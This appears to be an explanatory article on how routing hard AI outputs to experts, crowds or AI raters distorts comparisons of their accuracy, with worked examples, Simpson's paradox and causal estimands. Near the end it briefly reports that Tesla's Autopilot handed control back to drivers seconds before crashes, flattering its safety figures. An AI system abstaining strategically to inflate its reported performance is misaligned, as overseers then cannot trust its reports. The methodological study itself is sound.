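# Selection effects when comparing crowd and expert oversight of AI outputs

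## How AI outputs are divided between crowds, experts and AI raters

Companies and researchers who build AI systems collect judgments of their outputs to evaluate the systems, catch harmful behaviour and train the next version. Ordinary people, paid or volunteer, do some of this judging, specialists do some, and other AI systems now do much of it. Specialists cost the most, so developers often give them only the cases that look hard.

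Because specialists and ordinary people judge different AI outputs under this arrangement, comparing how often each group is right doesn't by itself show which group judges better. The gap between their scores reflects both the raters' skill and the difficulty of the outputs they judged. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a selection effect.

An *item* is one AI output, or one question about an AI output, that somebody has to judge. A *crowd rater* is a paid or volunteer judge with no specialist training in the item's subject, and an *expert rater* is a judge chosen for their training or experience in that subject. These are roles more than types of people, so a cardiologist can be an expert rater of an answer about heart rhythm and a crowd rater of an answer about tax.

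### What raters judge

The most clear-cut job is fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed raters single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The raters searched the web and marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, or said that they couldn't confidently assess it. The researchers then reduced the ratings to "accurate" and "inaccurate" and compared them with an *answer key*, the labels that researchers treat as correct when they score raters. People have to write the answer key too, and they are often experts.

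Other raters say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors enter a prompt and see two AI models' replies side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Preferences have no answer key, so accuracy means little here unless researchers supply an outside standard.

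Whether a safety label fits is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of taste. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, raters decided whether an exchange between a student and a tutor showed the risk named in its label, such as the tutor doing the student's thinking. Experts do not always agree on such questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate.

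### Why experts are scarce

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, shows how much screening and time expert grading can take. It required experts to have at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average expert on the project had fourteen. Candidates also went through a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Grading a single comparison took over an hour on average, while the crowd raters in the Gemini study got through about 25 sentences an hour. A sentence is much less to judge than a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and the outputs that need an expert tend to be the ones that take longer to judge.

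In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that cheaper raters are not good enough on some subjects, because a non-specialist reading medical advice may judge its tone or length while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right. They have an interest in this conclusion because they write for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluation systems from expert judgment. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared experts, students, crowd workers and an AI model on a language task, also rated the expert labels highest. The project then had to limit expert labelling to part of the task because expert time was scarce.

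AI raters evaluate many of the outputs that crowds and experts do not. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls them the default way to evaluate open-ended model behaviour. OpenAI built one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not treat it as a full substitute for expert raters.

The *router* is the rule, model or person that decides which raters judge each item. A *flagged item* is one that the router sends to experts or, where an AI rater comes first, to humans. An *oversight scheme* consists of the raters, the router and the rule for combining the raters' answers.

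Such schemes matter more as AI systems improve. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not reliably judge alone, for example by giving the human rater an AI critic that points out flaws. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean able to handle many outputs.

### How items reach the experts

The simplest way to route outputs is by subject matter, which doesn't require anyone to estimate how hard each item is. In GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, people from the relevant occupation grade each task.

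A router can also try to predict difficulty. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the online retailer Wayfair, where an AI model decides whether a product photograph can be a listing's main image under eleven business rules. The model can answer directly or after longer, more expensive reasoning. A small separate model estimates how likely each mode is to get the item right, and the item goes to a human reviewer if both will probably fail or neither estimate is high enough. In a test on 1,405 items, about 22% went to reviewers, and the whole scheme was 82.8% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the reasoning mode alone. But the researchers counted every human-reviewed item as correct, so the result doesn't measure how good the reviewers are.

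Items are also commonly sent to an expert when the first raters disagree. In *SafeTutors*, three crowd raters labelled each item "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and the majority label stood. A senior researcher in the learning sciences decided the 152 of 3,600 items on which all three differed. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) instead uses disagreement between AI models to direct expert effort. On 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, the majority verdict of three models became less accurate as the models disagreed more.

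In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used both human and AI disagreement to select sections of chatbot answers to medical questions for expert review. A mixed group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked the sections for errors, as did an AI judge. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, including 402 selected because the first-pass annotators disagreed with one another and 389 selected because only the AI judge had found an error.

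When an AI rater goes first, its confidence can determine which outputs go to human raters. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater fifty times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. When confidence was 0.62 or below, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of crowd raters from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. The rule flagged 280 of 1,918 sentences and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

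The gain is real but may not hold on other data. The researchers chose that threshold from those that did best on the same sentences, which somewhat inflates the result. In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) fitted their routers on some items and tested them on others, across eight datasets relevant to AI safety. People and AI made different mistakes, so a perfect router would have gained more than ten percentage points. The actual routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone, even with the best policy for each set-up picked after the fact.

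On some platforms, raters choose what they rate. Arena picks the two models, but the visitor writes the prompt and decides whether to vote. Leaving without voting is a form of *abstention*, a refusal to judge. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 of these comparisons in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* and note that the data reflect both the decision to use the site and the decision to vote. A visitor who asks about her own trade is in effect an expert rater for that item, even though no router assigned it to her.

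On Community Notes, part of the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, treat raters' attention as limited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) could not assign posts at random when comparing AI notes with human ones, because human contributors choose which posts to annotate. Human writers could also start sooner. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. Across the study, human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

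### The 2019 study of biomedical abstracts

Routing by predicted difficulty is older than the current chatbots. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) is an early test that used abstracts of clinical trials rather than AI outputs. Raters had to highlight certain phrases in the abstracts, including the words that describe the treatment. Crowd raters had already labelled nearly 5,000 abstracts. They seldom highlighted the wrong words but missed many of the right ones.

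The researchers counted a sentence as difficult if the crowd's highlighting differed from the experts'. Most of the collection had no expert labels, so there they used a text-extraction model's predictions instead. They then trained a second model to predict the difficulty score from the sentence alone. Difficulty measured this way correlated only weakly with disagreement among the raters (about 0.3), so a router based on predicted difficulty will flag rather different items from one based on disagreement.

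For the experiment, five people with advanced medical training relabelled the treatment phrases in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in another 1,000 chosen at random. About 250 abstracts were in both sets. One expert read each abstract, and the relabelling cost $3,000 in total. Yang and colleagues then trained the extraction model on different mixtures of labels and tested it on 191 abstracts with expert labels. They scored it from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of highlighted text that is correct with the share of the correct text that the model found.

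| Labels that the model learned from | F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowd labels on all abstracts | 65.25 |
| Expert labels on the difficult 1,000 only | 66.72 |
| Expert labels on the random 1,000 only | 67.04 |
| Expert labels on the difficult 1,000, crowd labels on the rest | 70.33 |
| Expert labels on the random 1,000, crowd labels on the rest | 68.34 |

Compared with using crowd labels for every abstract, using expert labels for the difficult abstracts added 5.1 points, while using the same number of expert labels for random abstracts added 3.1. The paper's text also reports a 3.5-point gain for the difficult set, but that is the gain from adding *crowd* labels on the remaining abstracts to expert labels on the difficult ones (from 66.72 to 70.33). The matching gain for the random set is 1.3 points.

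### Good practice, bad comparison

Yang and colleagues could compare the two groups fairly because every abstract that went to an expert already had crowd labels. Replacing the crowd labels with expert ones on the same abstracts raised F1 by 8.3 points on the difficult set and 6.5 on the random set. If their scheme were used in practice, this comparison would not be possible. To save money, it would send difficult abstracts only to experts and easy ones only to the crowd, so the two groups would label almost no abstracts in common.

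In Cecil and Freedman's study, when two first-pass annotators read the same section of a chatbot's answer, both found an error 2% of the time and neither did 82% of the time. For pairs of medical experts, the figures were 79% and 2%. The first-pass annotators saw everything the chatbots wrote, while the experts saw a subset that the paper describes as "biased towards error presence". Sending suspect sections to experts was the right use of their scarce time, but it means we can't tell from these percentages which group is stricter, though the experts may well be. Selection also affects accuracy scores. The crowd raters in the Gemini study scored 80.6% on all the sentences and 71.3% on the flagged ones, with no change in their skill.

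The people who choose between crowds, experts and AI raters mostly have practical concerns. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers in late 2025 about labelling projects they had worked on. They picked the group for variety, but it was small and all in North America. All ten said they had had to choose between experts, crowd workers, AI or some mixture, which Harvey and colleagues call by far the biggest decision in managing annotators. The interviewees saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost, time or similar limits kept them from using experts regularly. Some found that AI made fewer errors than people but that its errors were harder to explain. Two had trouble stopping crowd workers from using AI models to do the work. When workers do this, some of the judgments a project records as the crowd's are an AI rater's.

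## How routing hard items to experts can reverse a comparison

When items are routed to either the crowd or experts, the records don't show how each group would have done on the other's items. An invented example can supply those figures and show exactly how misleading the raw scores are.

Suppose a company has 1,000 items to judge, 800 easy and 200 hard. Crowd raters judge 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones correctly, while experts judge 98% and 80% correctly. The company can't afford to have experts judge every item, so it uses a router that flags the items it predicts to be hard. The router flags 160 of the 200 hard items and mistakenly flags 80 easy ones.

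| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd accuracy | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Expert accuracy | 98% | 80% | 94.4% |
| Items that go to the crowd | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Items that go to the experts | 80 | 160 | 240 |

The crowd gets 684 of its easy items and 24 of its hard ones right, for a total of 708 out of 760, or 93.2%. The experts get an average of 78.4 easy items and 128 hard ones right, for a total of 206.4 out of 240, or 86.0%.

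If the company reports one score per group, the experts trail the crowd by 7.2 points. Yet the experts are better on both easy and hard items, and if each group judged all 1,000 items, the experts would score 94.4% and the crowd 88.0%. The experts look worse because two-thirds of their items are hard, compared with one in nineteen of the crowd's. This happens even though the answer key is perfect, nobody skips an item and the router works fairly well.

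### The judgments that nobody made

Statisticians describe the missing figures with *potential outcomes*. An item's potential outcome for a group is whether that group would judge it correctly if the router sent it there, whether or not the router really does. Each item therefore has two. Write Y(expert) = 1 if the experts would get the item right and 0 if they would get it wrong, and define Y(crowd) in the same way. The effect of using experts on that item is

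Y(expert) − Y(crowd),

which is 1 if only the experts would be right, −1 if only the crowd would be right and 0 if the choice makes no difference. Once the router has chosen, the company observes one of the two numbers and never learns the other. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter, traces the notation to Neyman in 1923 and credits the statistician Don Rubin with its spread through the social sciences from the 1970s.

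The notation relies on two assumptions, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) spells out. The first is that an item's outcomes don't depend on where the other items go. An expert who tires after a long run of hard items would violate it. The second is that the treatment has only one version, so "an expert judges it" has to mean the same thing for every item. If some flagged items go to a specialist with twenty years of practice and others to a recent graduate, an item's Y(expert) depends on which of them judges it. Both assumptions are taken to hold in the 1,000-item example.

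### Splitting the gap

To explain the 7.2 points, we need to know how the crowd would have done on the 240 flagged items, which the company's records don't include. It would have got 76 of the 80 easy items and 96 of the 160 hard ones right, for a total of 172 out of 240, or 71.7%.

The raw gap is the experts' score on the flagged items minus the crowd's score on the unflagged ones. Subtracting 71.7 and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but divides it into two parts:

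86.0 − 93.2 = (86.0 − 71.7) + (71.7 − 93.2) = 14.3 − 21.5 = −7.2

The +14.3 is the difference between the experts and the crowd on the same items, so it is the experts' real effect on the items they were given. The −21.5 is the difference between the crowd's own results on two different sets of items. It is larger in magnitude, but it doesn't measure anything about the experts.

There is another way to divide the gap. The experts would have scored 97.1% on the unflagged items, and if we use that figure as the stepping stone instead, we get

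86.0 − 93.2 = (97.1 − 93.2) + (86.0 − 97.1) = 3.9 − 11.1 = −7.2

Now the difference in items accounts for only 11.1 points, because hard items lower experts' accuracy less than the crowd's. Both divisions are correct, but the first measures the experts' effect on flagged items and the second on unflagged items. So a claim that difficulty explains some number of points in a gap means little unless we know whose accuracy was used to measure difficulty.

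### Better routing makes experts look worse

The size of the distortion depends on which items reach the experts. In the table below, only the selection of those items changes. The experts always judge 240 of the 1,000 items, and both groups have the same skill as before.

| How the 240 items are chosen | Hard items among them | Crowd's score | Experts' score | Raw gap | Whole scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
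| Experts pick only easy items | 0 | 85.8% | 98.0% | +12.2 | 88.7% |
| At random | 48 | 88.0% | 94.4% | +6.4 | 89.5% |
| The router in the example | 160 | 93.2% | 86.0% | −7.2 | 91.4% |
| A router that catches every hard item | 200 | 95.0% | 83.0% | −12.0 | 92.1% |

Each scheme is more accurate than the one above it, and the experts look worse in each. A company that based bonuses on raw scores would reward experts for avoiding the hard items they were hired to judge.

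The raw gap equals the true difference over all items only under the random draw. Otherwise, the comparison is biased against whichever group gets the harder items. This bias can also favor the experts. For example, self-selection can nearly double their apparent lead.

Even a mediocre router can erase the experts' lead. With these accuracies, the raw gap reaches zero when about 101 of the 240 flagged items are hard, which is only half of all the hard items. Both groups then score about 90.4%, and an analyst could easily conclude that expertise makes no difference. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* makes the general point that deliberate choices can leave a real effect with no visible correlation.

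### Simpson's paradox

The reversal in the example is called *Simpson's paradox*, in which one option does better within every subgroup but worse when the subgroups are combined. In the textbook case, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), Charig, Webb and colleagues followed up patients who had had kidney stones removed in London hospitals. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and cost £3,500 a patient. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, succeeded in 83% of another 350 and cost £1,861 a patient.

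The picture changes if we separate the patients by the size of their stones.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
| Keyhole operation | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones. According to *Confounding*, a post on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, doctors tried to reserve open surgery for patients with very large stones because of its possible complications. Three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the keyhole patients. Like the experts in the 1,000-item example, open surgery was the expensive option and got the difficult cases.

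We can estimate how the two treatments would have compared on the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to that mix gives an overall success rate of 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the keyhole operation, almost exactly the original figures swapped.

This calculation works only if stone size alone affected both the choice of treatment and the result. *Confounding* points out that an experienced surgeon's availability could also have affected both, and that we have no way of knowing whether accounting for it would reverse the answer again. The invented example is safer because its difficulty labels are correct by construction, whereas difficulty labels for real AI outputs are usually somebody's estimates.

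Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute the paradox to an overlooked confounding variable that is unevenly allocated. A confounding variable is related to both the treatment and the outcome, just as item difficulty is related to both the router's choice and the raters' accuracy. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee's definition of the paradox as the extreme form of confounding. This definition is useful because most confounded comparisons shrink or inflate a real difference without reversing it, and the result then doesn't look odd enough to make anyone check.

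The paradox can't happen to the effects themselves. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a one-line proof: the effect over all items is the average of the effects in the subgroups, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the items. In the example, experts add 3 points on easy items and 20 on hard ones, so over all items they add

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 points.

If both subgroup effects are positive, the total effect must be positive too. This rule doesn't apply to the raw scores because they weight easy and hard items differently for the crowd and the experts. Easy items make up 94.7% of the crowd's score and 33.3% of the experts'.

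### Which difference answers which question

The experts' advantage has so far been 6.4, 14.3 and 3.9 points, and all three figures are correct. Each is for a different *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is trying to measure. People who argue about whether experts are worth the money are often arguing about different estimands.

| Comparison | Experts | Crowd | Difference | Decision it serves |
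|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 94.4% | 88.0% | +6.4 | Which group to hire if one group will judge everything |
| The 240 flagged items | 86.0% | 71.7% | +14.3 | Whether to go on paying experts for flagged items |
| The 760 unflagged items | 97.1% | 93.2% | +3.9 | Whether to extend expert review to everything else |
| Items at the router's threshold | 89.0% | 77.5% | +11.5 | Whether to flag slightly more or slightly fewer items |

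The average effect of using experts differs between flagged items, unflagged items and all items because two things vary with difficulty. Experts add far more on hard items than on easy ones, and the router flags 80% of hard items but only 10% of easy ones. If either were the same for hard and easy items, the average effect would be the same in all three groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes these two conditions, a varying effect and a varying chance of treatment, in a study of pay and remote work.

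When people ask who is better, most mean the difference over all items, which statisticians call the average treatment effect. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) recommends it to decision makers considering a universal policy, such as a company that wants a single supplier for all its labels. But a company that routes its items has already rejected that policy, so the overall difference is often irrelevant to its day-to-day decisions.

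The difference on flagged items is what statisticians call the effect on the treated. It measures what the company would lose if it cut the expert budget and gave those 240 items back to the crowd, which is about 34 correct judgments. It can't be used to estimate the gain from hiring more experts, because applying the 14.3 points to all 1,000 items would predict 143 extra correct judgments when the company would get 64.

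When deciding whether to expand a programme, the relevant figure is the effect on the untreated. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends it for planning how to extend a programme to people not yet in it. *Who Is the Regression About?* goes further and argues that policy questions usually concern the untreated, since whether more jobs should go remote is a question about jobs that are not remote now. That seems too strong for oversight, where expert time is scarce and managers must defend the existing budget at least as often as they can enlarge it.

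Calculating the difference between experts and crowd at the threshold requires one more assumption, about how the router flags items. Suppose it estimates the probability that each item is hard, flags everything at 50% or above, and gets these probabilities right. Half of the items at the threshold are then hard, so on threshold items the experts would score 89.0% and the crowd 77.5%, a difference of 11.5 points. A different share of hard items at the threshold would change this difference, but as long as that share rises with the router's estimate, the difference must lie between the 3.9 points for unflagged items and the 14.3 points for flagged ones.

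The distinction matters when a company decides which items to send to experts. If an expert judgment costs as much as ten crowd judgments, moving an item from the crowd to an expert adds the cost of nine crowd judgments. Each additional correct judgment then costs as much as about 63 crowd judgments on the flagged items, 78 at the threshold, and 231 on the unflagged items. A company willing to pay the price of 100 crowd judgments for each additional correct one should keep its experts on the flagged items and flag a few more, but not send them everything. If it used only the overall difference of 6.4 points, it would calculate a cost of about 141 crowd judgments and stop using experts altogether.

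*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies causal inference to AI systems that hand some cases to humans. It treats the router's decision as the treatment, and the correctness of the AI's and the human's answers as the two potential outcomes. The paper tests seven such systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. With the best system on a hate speech dataset, humans were 1.9 points more accurate than the AI when they took every item. When they took only the tenth of items that the system ranked highest for handing over, they were 29.5 points more accurate on those items. A report could quote either figure as the value of human review, although the second is about fifteen times the first.

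### Comparing whole schemes

The last estimand compares complete oversight schemes rather than groups of raters. If the crowd judges all 1,000 items, 88.0% of the final judgments are correct. Routing hard items to experts raises this to 91.4%, and having experts judge every item raises it to 94.4%. A company choosing among the three schemes should compare each scheme's accuracy and cost.

They connect to the earlier differences in a simple way. Routing changes nothing on the unflagged items, so its gain over the crowd alone is the experts' effect on flagged items multiplied by the share of items flagged:

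0.24 × 14.3 = 3.4 points

Palomba and colleagues prove the same relation for AI systems that defer to humans. The relation also works in the other direction. Switching from routing to using experts on every item would add 0.76 × 3.9 = 3.0 points.

At the prices above, the crowd alone costs 1,000 units, routing costs 3,160 and experts on everything cost 10,000. Routing achieves more than half of the possible improvement for about a quarter of the extra money. Sending 240 random items to the experts would cost the same as routing but reach only 89.5%, so about 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained by routing come from the router's choice of items. The other 1.5 come from having experts judge 240 items.

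### The Gemini fact-checking data

The numbers so far are invented, but Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's factual accuracy contains nearly everything needed to repeat the exercise on real judgments. Here the AI rater passes its flagged items to the crowd, which takes the role the experts had before. Jain and colleagues had both the AI and the crowd rate all 1,918 sentences, so both potential outcomes are available for every item.

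On the 280 flagged sentences, the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Their accuracies on the other 1,638 sentences can be calculated from the overall figures, 87.7% for the AI and 80.6% for the crowd. The AI was right on about 1,682 sentences overall and about 169 of the flagged ones, which leaves 1,513 of the other 1,638, or 92.4%. The crowd was right on about 1,546 overall and about 200 of the flagged ones, which leaves 1,346, or 82.2%.

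| | AI rater | Crowd majority | Crowd minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% | −7.1 |
| 280 flagged sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% | +10.8 |
| 1,638 unflagged sentences | 92.4% | 82.2% | −10.2 |

Now imagine a company that runs this scheme and scores each rater on the items it handled. The AI gets 92.4% and the crowd 71.3%. On those figures the crowd is 21.1 points worse, and somebody would probably propose dropping it and letting the AI judge everything. That would be a mistake. The gap divides in the same way as before:

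71.3 − 92.4 = (71.3 − 60.5) + (60.5 − 92.4) = 10.8 − 31.9 = −21.1

The AI is 31.9 points less accurate on the items it hands over to the crowd than on those it keeps. This difference hides the crowd's advantage, because the crowd is 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the items handed over. The overall gain is again this advantage multiplied by the share of items handed over. Here that share is 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, so the crowd raises the scheme's accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

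The crowd is better on the flagged sentences and worse on the rest, so this is not Simpson's paradox, which requires the same winner in both groups. The raw scores are right about which does better over all sentences, though they make its lead three times too large. But they mislead about who should judge the flagged sentences, which is the question the company has to answer. In the 1,000-item example, routing saved money, but using experts on everything would have been more accurate. On the Gemini sentences, the mixture does better than either the AI or the crowd alone.

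The 10.8-point difference, measured on 280 sentences, is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the researchers' statistical model, a difference that large would have a 0.6% probability if there were no real one. But the choice of threshold somewhat inflated the scheme's overall gain, and since that gain is the 10.8-point effect multiplied by a share, the choice inflated the effect too.

The scheme's accuracy peaks at a threshold of around 0.62. Small changes to the threshold there barely affect total accuracy, so the crowd and the AI must be about equally good on sentences close to the threshold. Palomba and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the human advantage at the threshold was near zero wherever total accuracy levelled off. The crowd's average advantage of 10.8 points is therefore no reason to send it more sentences. Jain and colleagues found that routing beat the AI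 alone only at thresholds below 0.74.

"The crowd" in these figures means a majority vote of about five or six raters for each sentence. Individual ratings were less accurate, averaging 75.1% over all the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority. In a later round, individual crowd raters working without help averaged 67.3% on the 280 flagged sentences, which would put their advantage over the AI at about 7 points instead of 11. The scoring rules also matter a little, because the researchers counted a tied vote as "inaccurate" and an answer of "can't confidently assess" as wrong. The crowd's accuracy changed again in their later experiments with AI assistance and with more practised raters.

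A company that runs such a scheme could fill in part of this table from its own records. The AI has to rate every sentence before anyone knows its confidence, so the records would hold both AI and crowd verdicts on the flagged sentences. With an answer key, the company could calculate the 10.8-point effect on those sentences. It would have no crowd verdicts on the 1,638 unflagged sentences, so it couldn't calculate the effect on them (−10.2) or the overall effect (−7.1). When a crowd or an expert goes first and nobody repeats the work, the company has to estimate even the flagged-item effect from routed records.

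### When total accuracy is enough

A manager could reply that the company wants correct judgments, so if routing hard items to experts produces more of them than the alternatives, it doesn't matter which raters deserve the credit.

Total accuracy is the right measure for choosing between complete schemes, as long as the schemes are judged against the same answer key on the same items, or on random samples from the same supply. On the Gemini sentences, 89.3% beats 87.7%, and we can see this without knowing the crowd's score on any part of the data. A manager who looks at total accuracy also has less reason to punish the group that gets the hard items. The only weakness is that the comparison needs a figure for the alternative. A routed scheme's records give its own total of 91.4%, but someone must have the crowd judge some flagged items to learn that the crowd alone would have reached 88.0%.

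Palomba and colleagues are more critical, objecting that researchers usually evaluate systems that defer to humans by total accuracy alone. They show that the change in total accuracy understates the effect on the flagged items. With 14.6% of items flagged, an effect of 10.8 points becomes a gain of 1.6, which a reader could dismiss as negligible. But the change in the total is just the effect on flagged items multiplied by the share flagged, so the two always have the same sign, and anyone who knows the share can calculate one from the other. On a dataset of galaxy images, Palomba and colleagues found that total accuracy rose when humans took 10% or 20% of the items, while the effect on those items was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that deferring to humans would not improve on full automation there, but the rise in total accuracy was equally uncertain. The estimated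 effects on those items were positive, at 9.6 and 6.8 points, but failed a significance test that the researchers had made very strict to allow for the hundreds of comparisons they ran.

Total accuracy is an even worse guide when some errors matter more than others. Suppose the company drops its experts and instead gives the crowd a checklist that raises its accuracy on easy items from 95% to 99.5% but doesn't help with hard ones. Total accuracy is now 91.6%, slightly above the routed scheme's 91.4%, but there are 80 errors on hard items instead of 48. If the easy items are trivia questions and the hard ones are about drug doses, the company should keep its experts.

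An overall gain in accuracy can also hide differences in who benefits. On a set of chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues estimated that handing a fifth of the cases to a human raised accuracy on the flagged male patients by about 26 points. For female patients, the estimates were smaller and not distinguishable from zero. This doesn't establish that the effect differed by sex, because one estimate can pass a significance test and another fail it without the two being distinguishable from each other. It is still a reason to compute the effect separately for each group of patients before adopting a scheme because of its overall gain.

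Comparing totals from different months is open to the same selection problem as comparing scores from different raters. *Confounding* describes the assumption that makes prediction possible here: a case's chance of success depends on its condition and the procedure, and this relation stays the same when the mix of cases changes. Suppose this holds for the company's raters and router, and next month 400 of the 1,000 items are hard instead of 200. The routed scheme's accuracy falls from 91.4% to 87.6%, although every rater is as good as before and the router catches the same share of hard items. The crowd alone would have fallen further, from 88.0% to 81.0%. Routing therefore helps more in the second month, adding 6.6 points instead of 3.4, even though the scheme's total is lower.

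## What a skipped item hides

A router decides which items reach a rater, but the rater can then decline to judge some of them. Crowd workers choose "unsure", experts leave hard cases blank, and developers set AI raters to return no verdict when confidence is low. If raters skip the items they would have got wrong, their scores rise even though their skill hasn't improved.

For a rater who can skip items, *coverage* is the share of items the rater judges, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those judgments that are correct. Neither means much without the other, because a rater can reach 100% selective accuracy by judging only the easiest item.

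When a rater skips an item, the rater does the selecting instead of a router, usually after reading the item and with some sense of how likely they are to be right. The rater's reasons for skipping are seldom recorded, although a router's score for each item often is. A low-confidence answer differs from a skip because an analyst can still score it. But if the analyst reports accuracy only for confident answers, as happens in some debate experiments, the low-confidence answers are left out just as skipped items are.

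### How far off the score can be

Suppose a cautious rater answers 800 of 1,000 items and gets 720 of those (90%) right. Their accuracy over all 1,000 items could be anywhere from 72%, if they would have got every skipped item wrong, to 92%, if they would have got every one right. The width of this range always equals the share of items skipped, so collecting more items doesn't narrow it.

A bold rater who answers all 1,000 items and gets 850 right has a selective accuracy of 85%, below the cautious rater's 90%. But the cautious rater's accuracy over all items could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, so we can't tell which rater is more accurate overall.

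Mild assumptions narrow the range a little. If every item is a yes-or-no question and the cautious rater would do at least as well as a coin flip on the skipped ones, their overall accuracy is at least 82%. If they would do no better on the skipped items than on the ones they answered, it is at most 90%. The bold rater's 85% is still inside this range.

Forensic science has a real example with higher stakes. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) examines the tests that US judges rely on when deciding whether to admit an expert's comparison of bullets or fingerprints. In one test of bullet comparisons, examiners wrongly declared a match in 20 of 2,842 decisions, or 0.7%. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that examiners left about 35% of the bullet comparisons in the whole study unanswered. If the same share was missing from this test, the true error rate could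 be anywhere from about 0.5% to 35%. The top of that range isn't believable, but the 0.7% figure assumes that examiners would have made errors at the same rate on the roughly 1,500 comparisons they left unanswered.

### Skips as missing data

To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst has to assume something about why the rater skipped the item. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) sets out what is needed for a classifier that can abstain, where a classifier is an AI system that sorts inputs into categories. It defines the classifier's *counterfactual score* as the score it would get if it could not abstain. In one example, a company offers a free version of a classifier, which abstains on some inputs, and a paid version, which always answers. A customer who has only the free version's answers wants to know how good the paid version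 is.

Let X be the item, S the score the classifier would get on it (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and R an indicator that is 1 if the classifier abstains and 0 if it answers. The counterfactual score is E[S], the average of S over all items. The analyst sees S only where R = 0, and the average of those values is the selective accuracy, E[S | R = 0].

Choe and colleagues need two conditions to estimate a classifier's accuracy on all items from its scores on the items it answered. The first is that scores are *missing at random*: among items with the same X, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to whether it would have been right. Despite the name, the classifier may skip hard items far more often than easy ones, as long as X captures the difficulty. Selective accuracy is generally a fair estimate of accuracy on all items only if the skipped items are a random subset, which is a much stronger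 condition.

The second condition is *overlap*, also called positivity. Every kind of item must have at least some small chance of getting an answer.

Classifiers meet the first condition almost automatically. For a given item, the classifier's prediction is fixed, so whether it is right depends only on the correct label. If the classifier has never had access to that label, the label can't affect whether it abstains on the item. This argument fails if the test items were in the training data.

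Overlap is the harder condition to meet, because many systems abstain by a fixed rule, such as skipping every item with confidence below 0.8. The analyst then never sees an answer to any item the rule skips. The data would look the same whether the classifier would have been right on all of those items or none, so the counterfactual score is *unidentifiable* and the analyst can only bound it.

Choe and colleagues propose a policy remedy in which auditors could require vendors to supply a version of their system that answers an agreed fraction of the items it would normally skip. Vendors have reasons to resist. The paper cites a US road-safety investigation which found that, in 16 incidents, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash, which made its safety figures look better.

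### The doubly robust estimator

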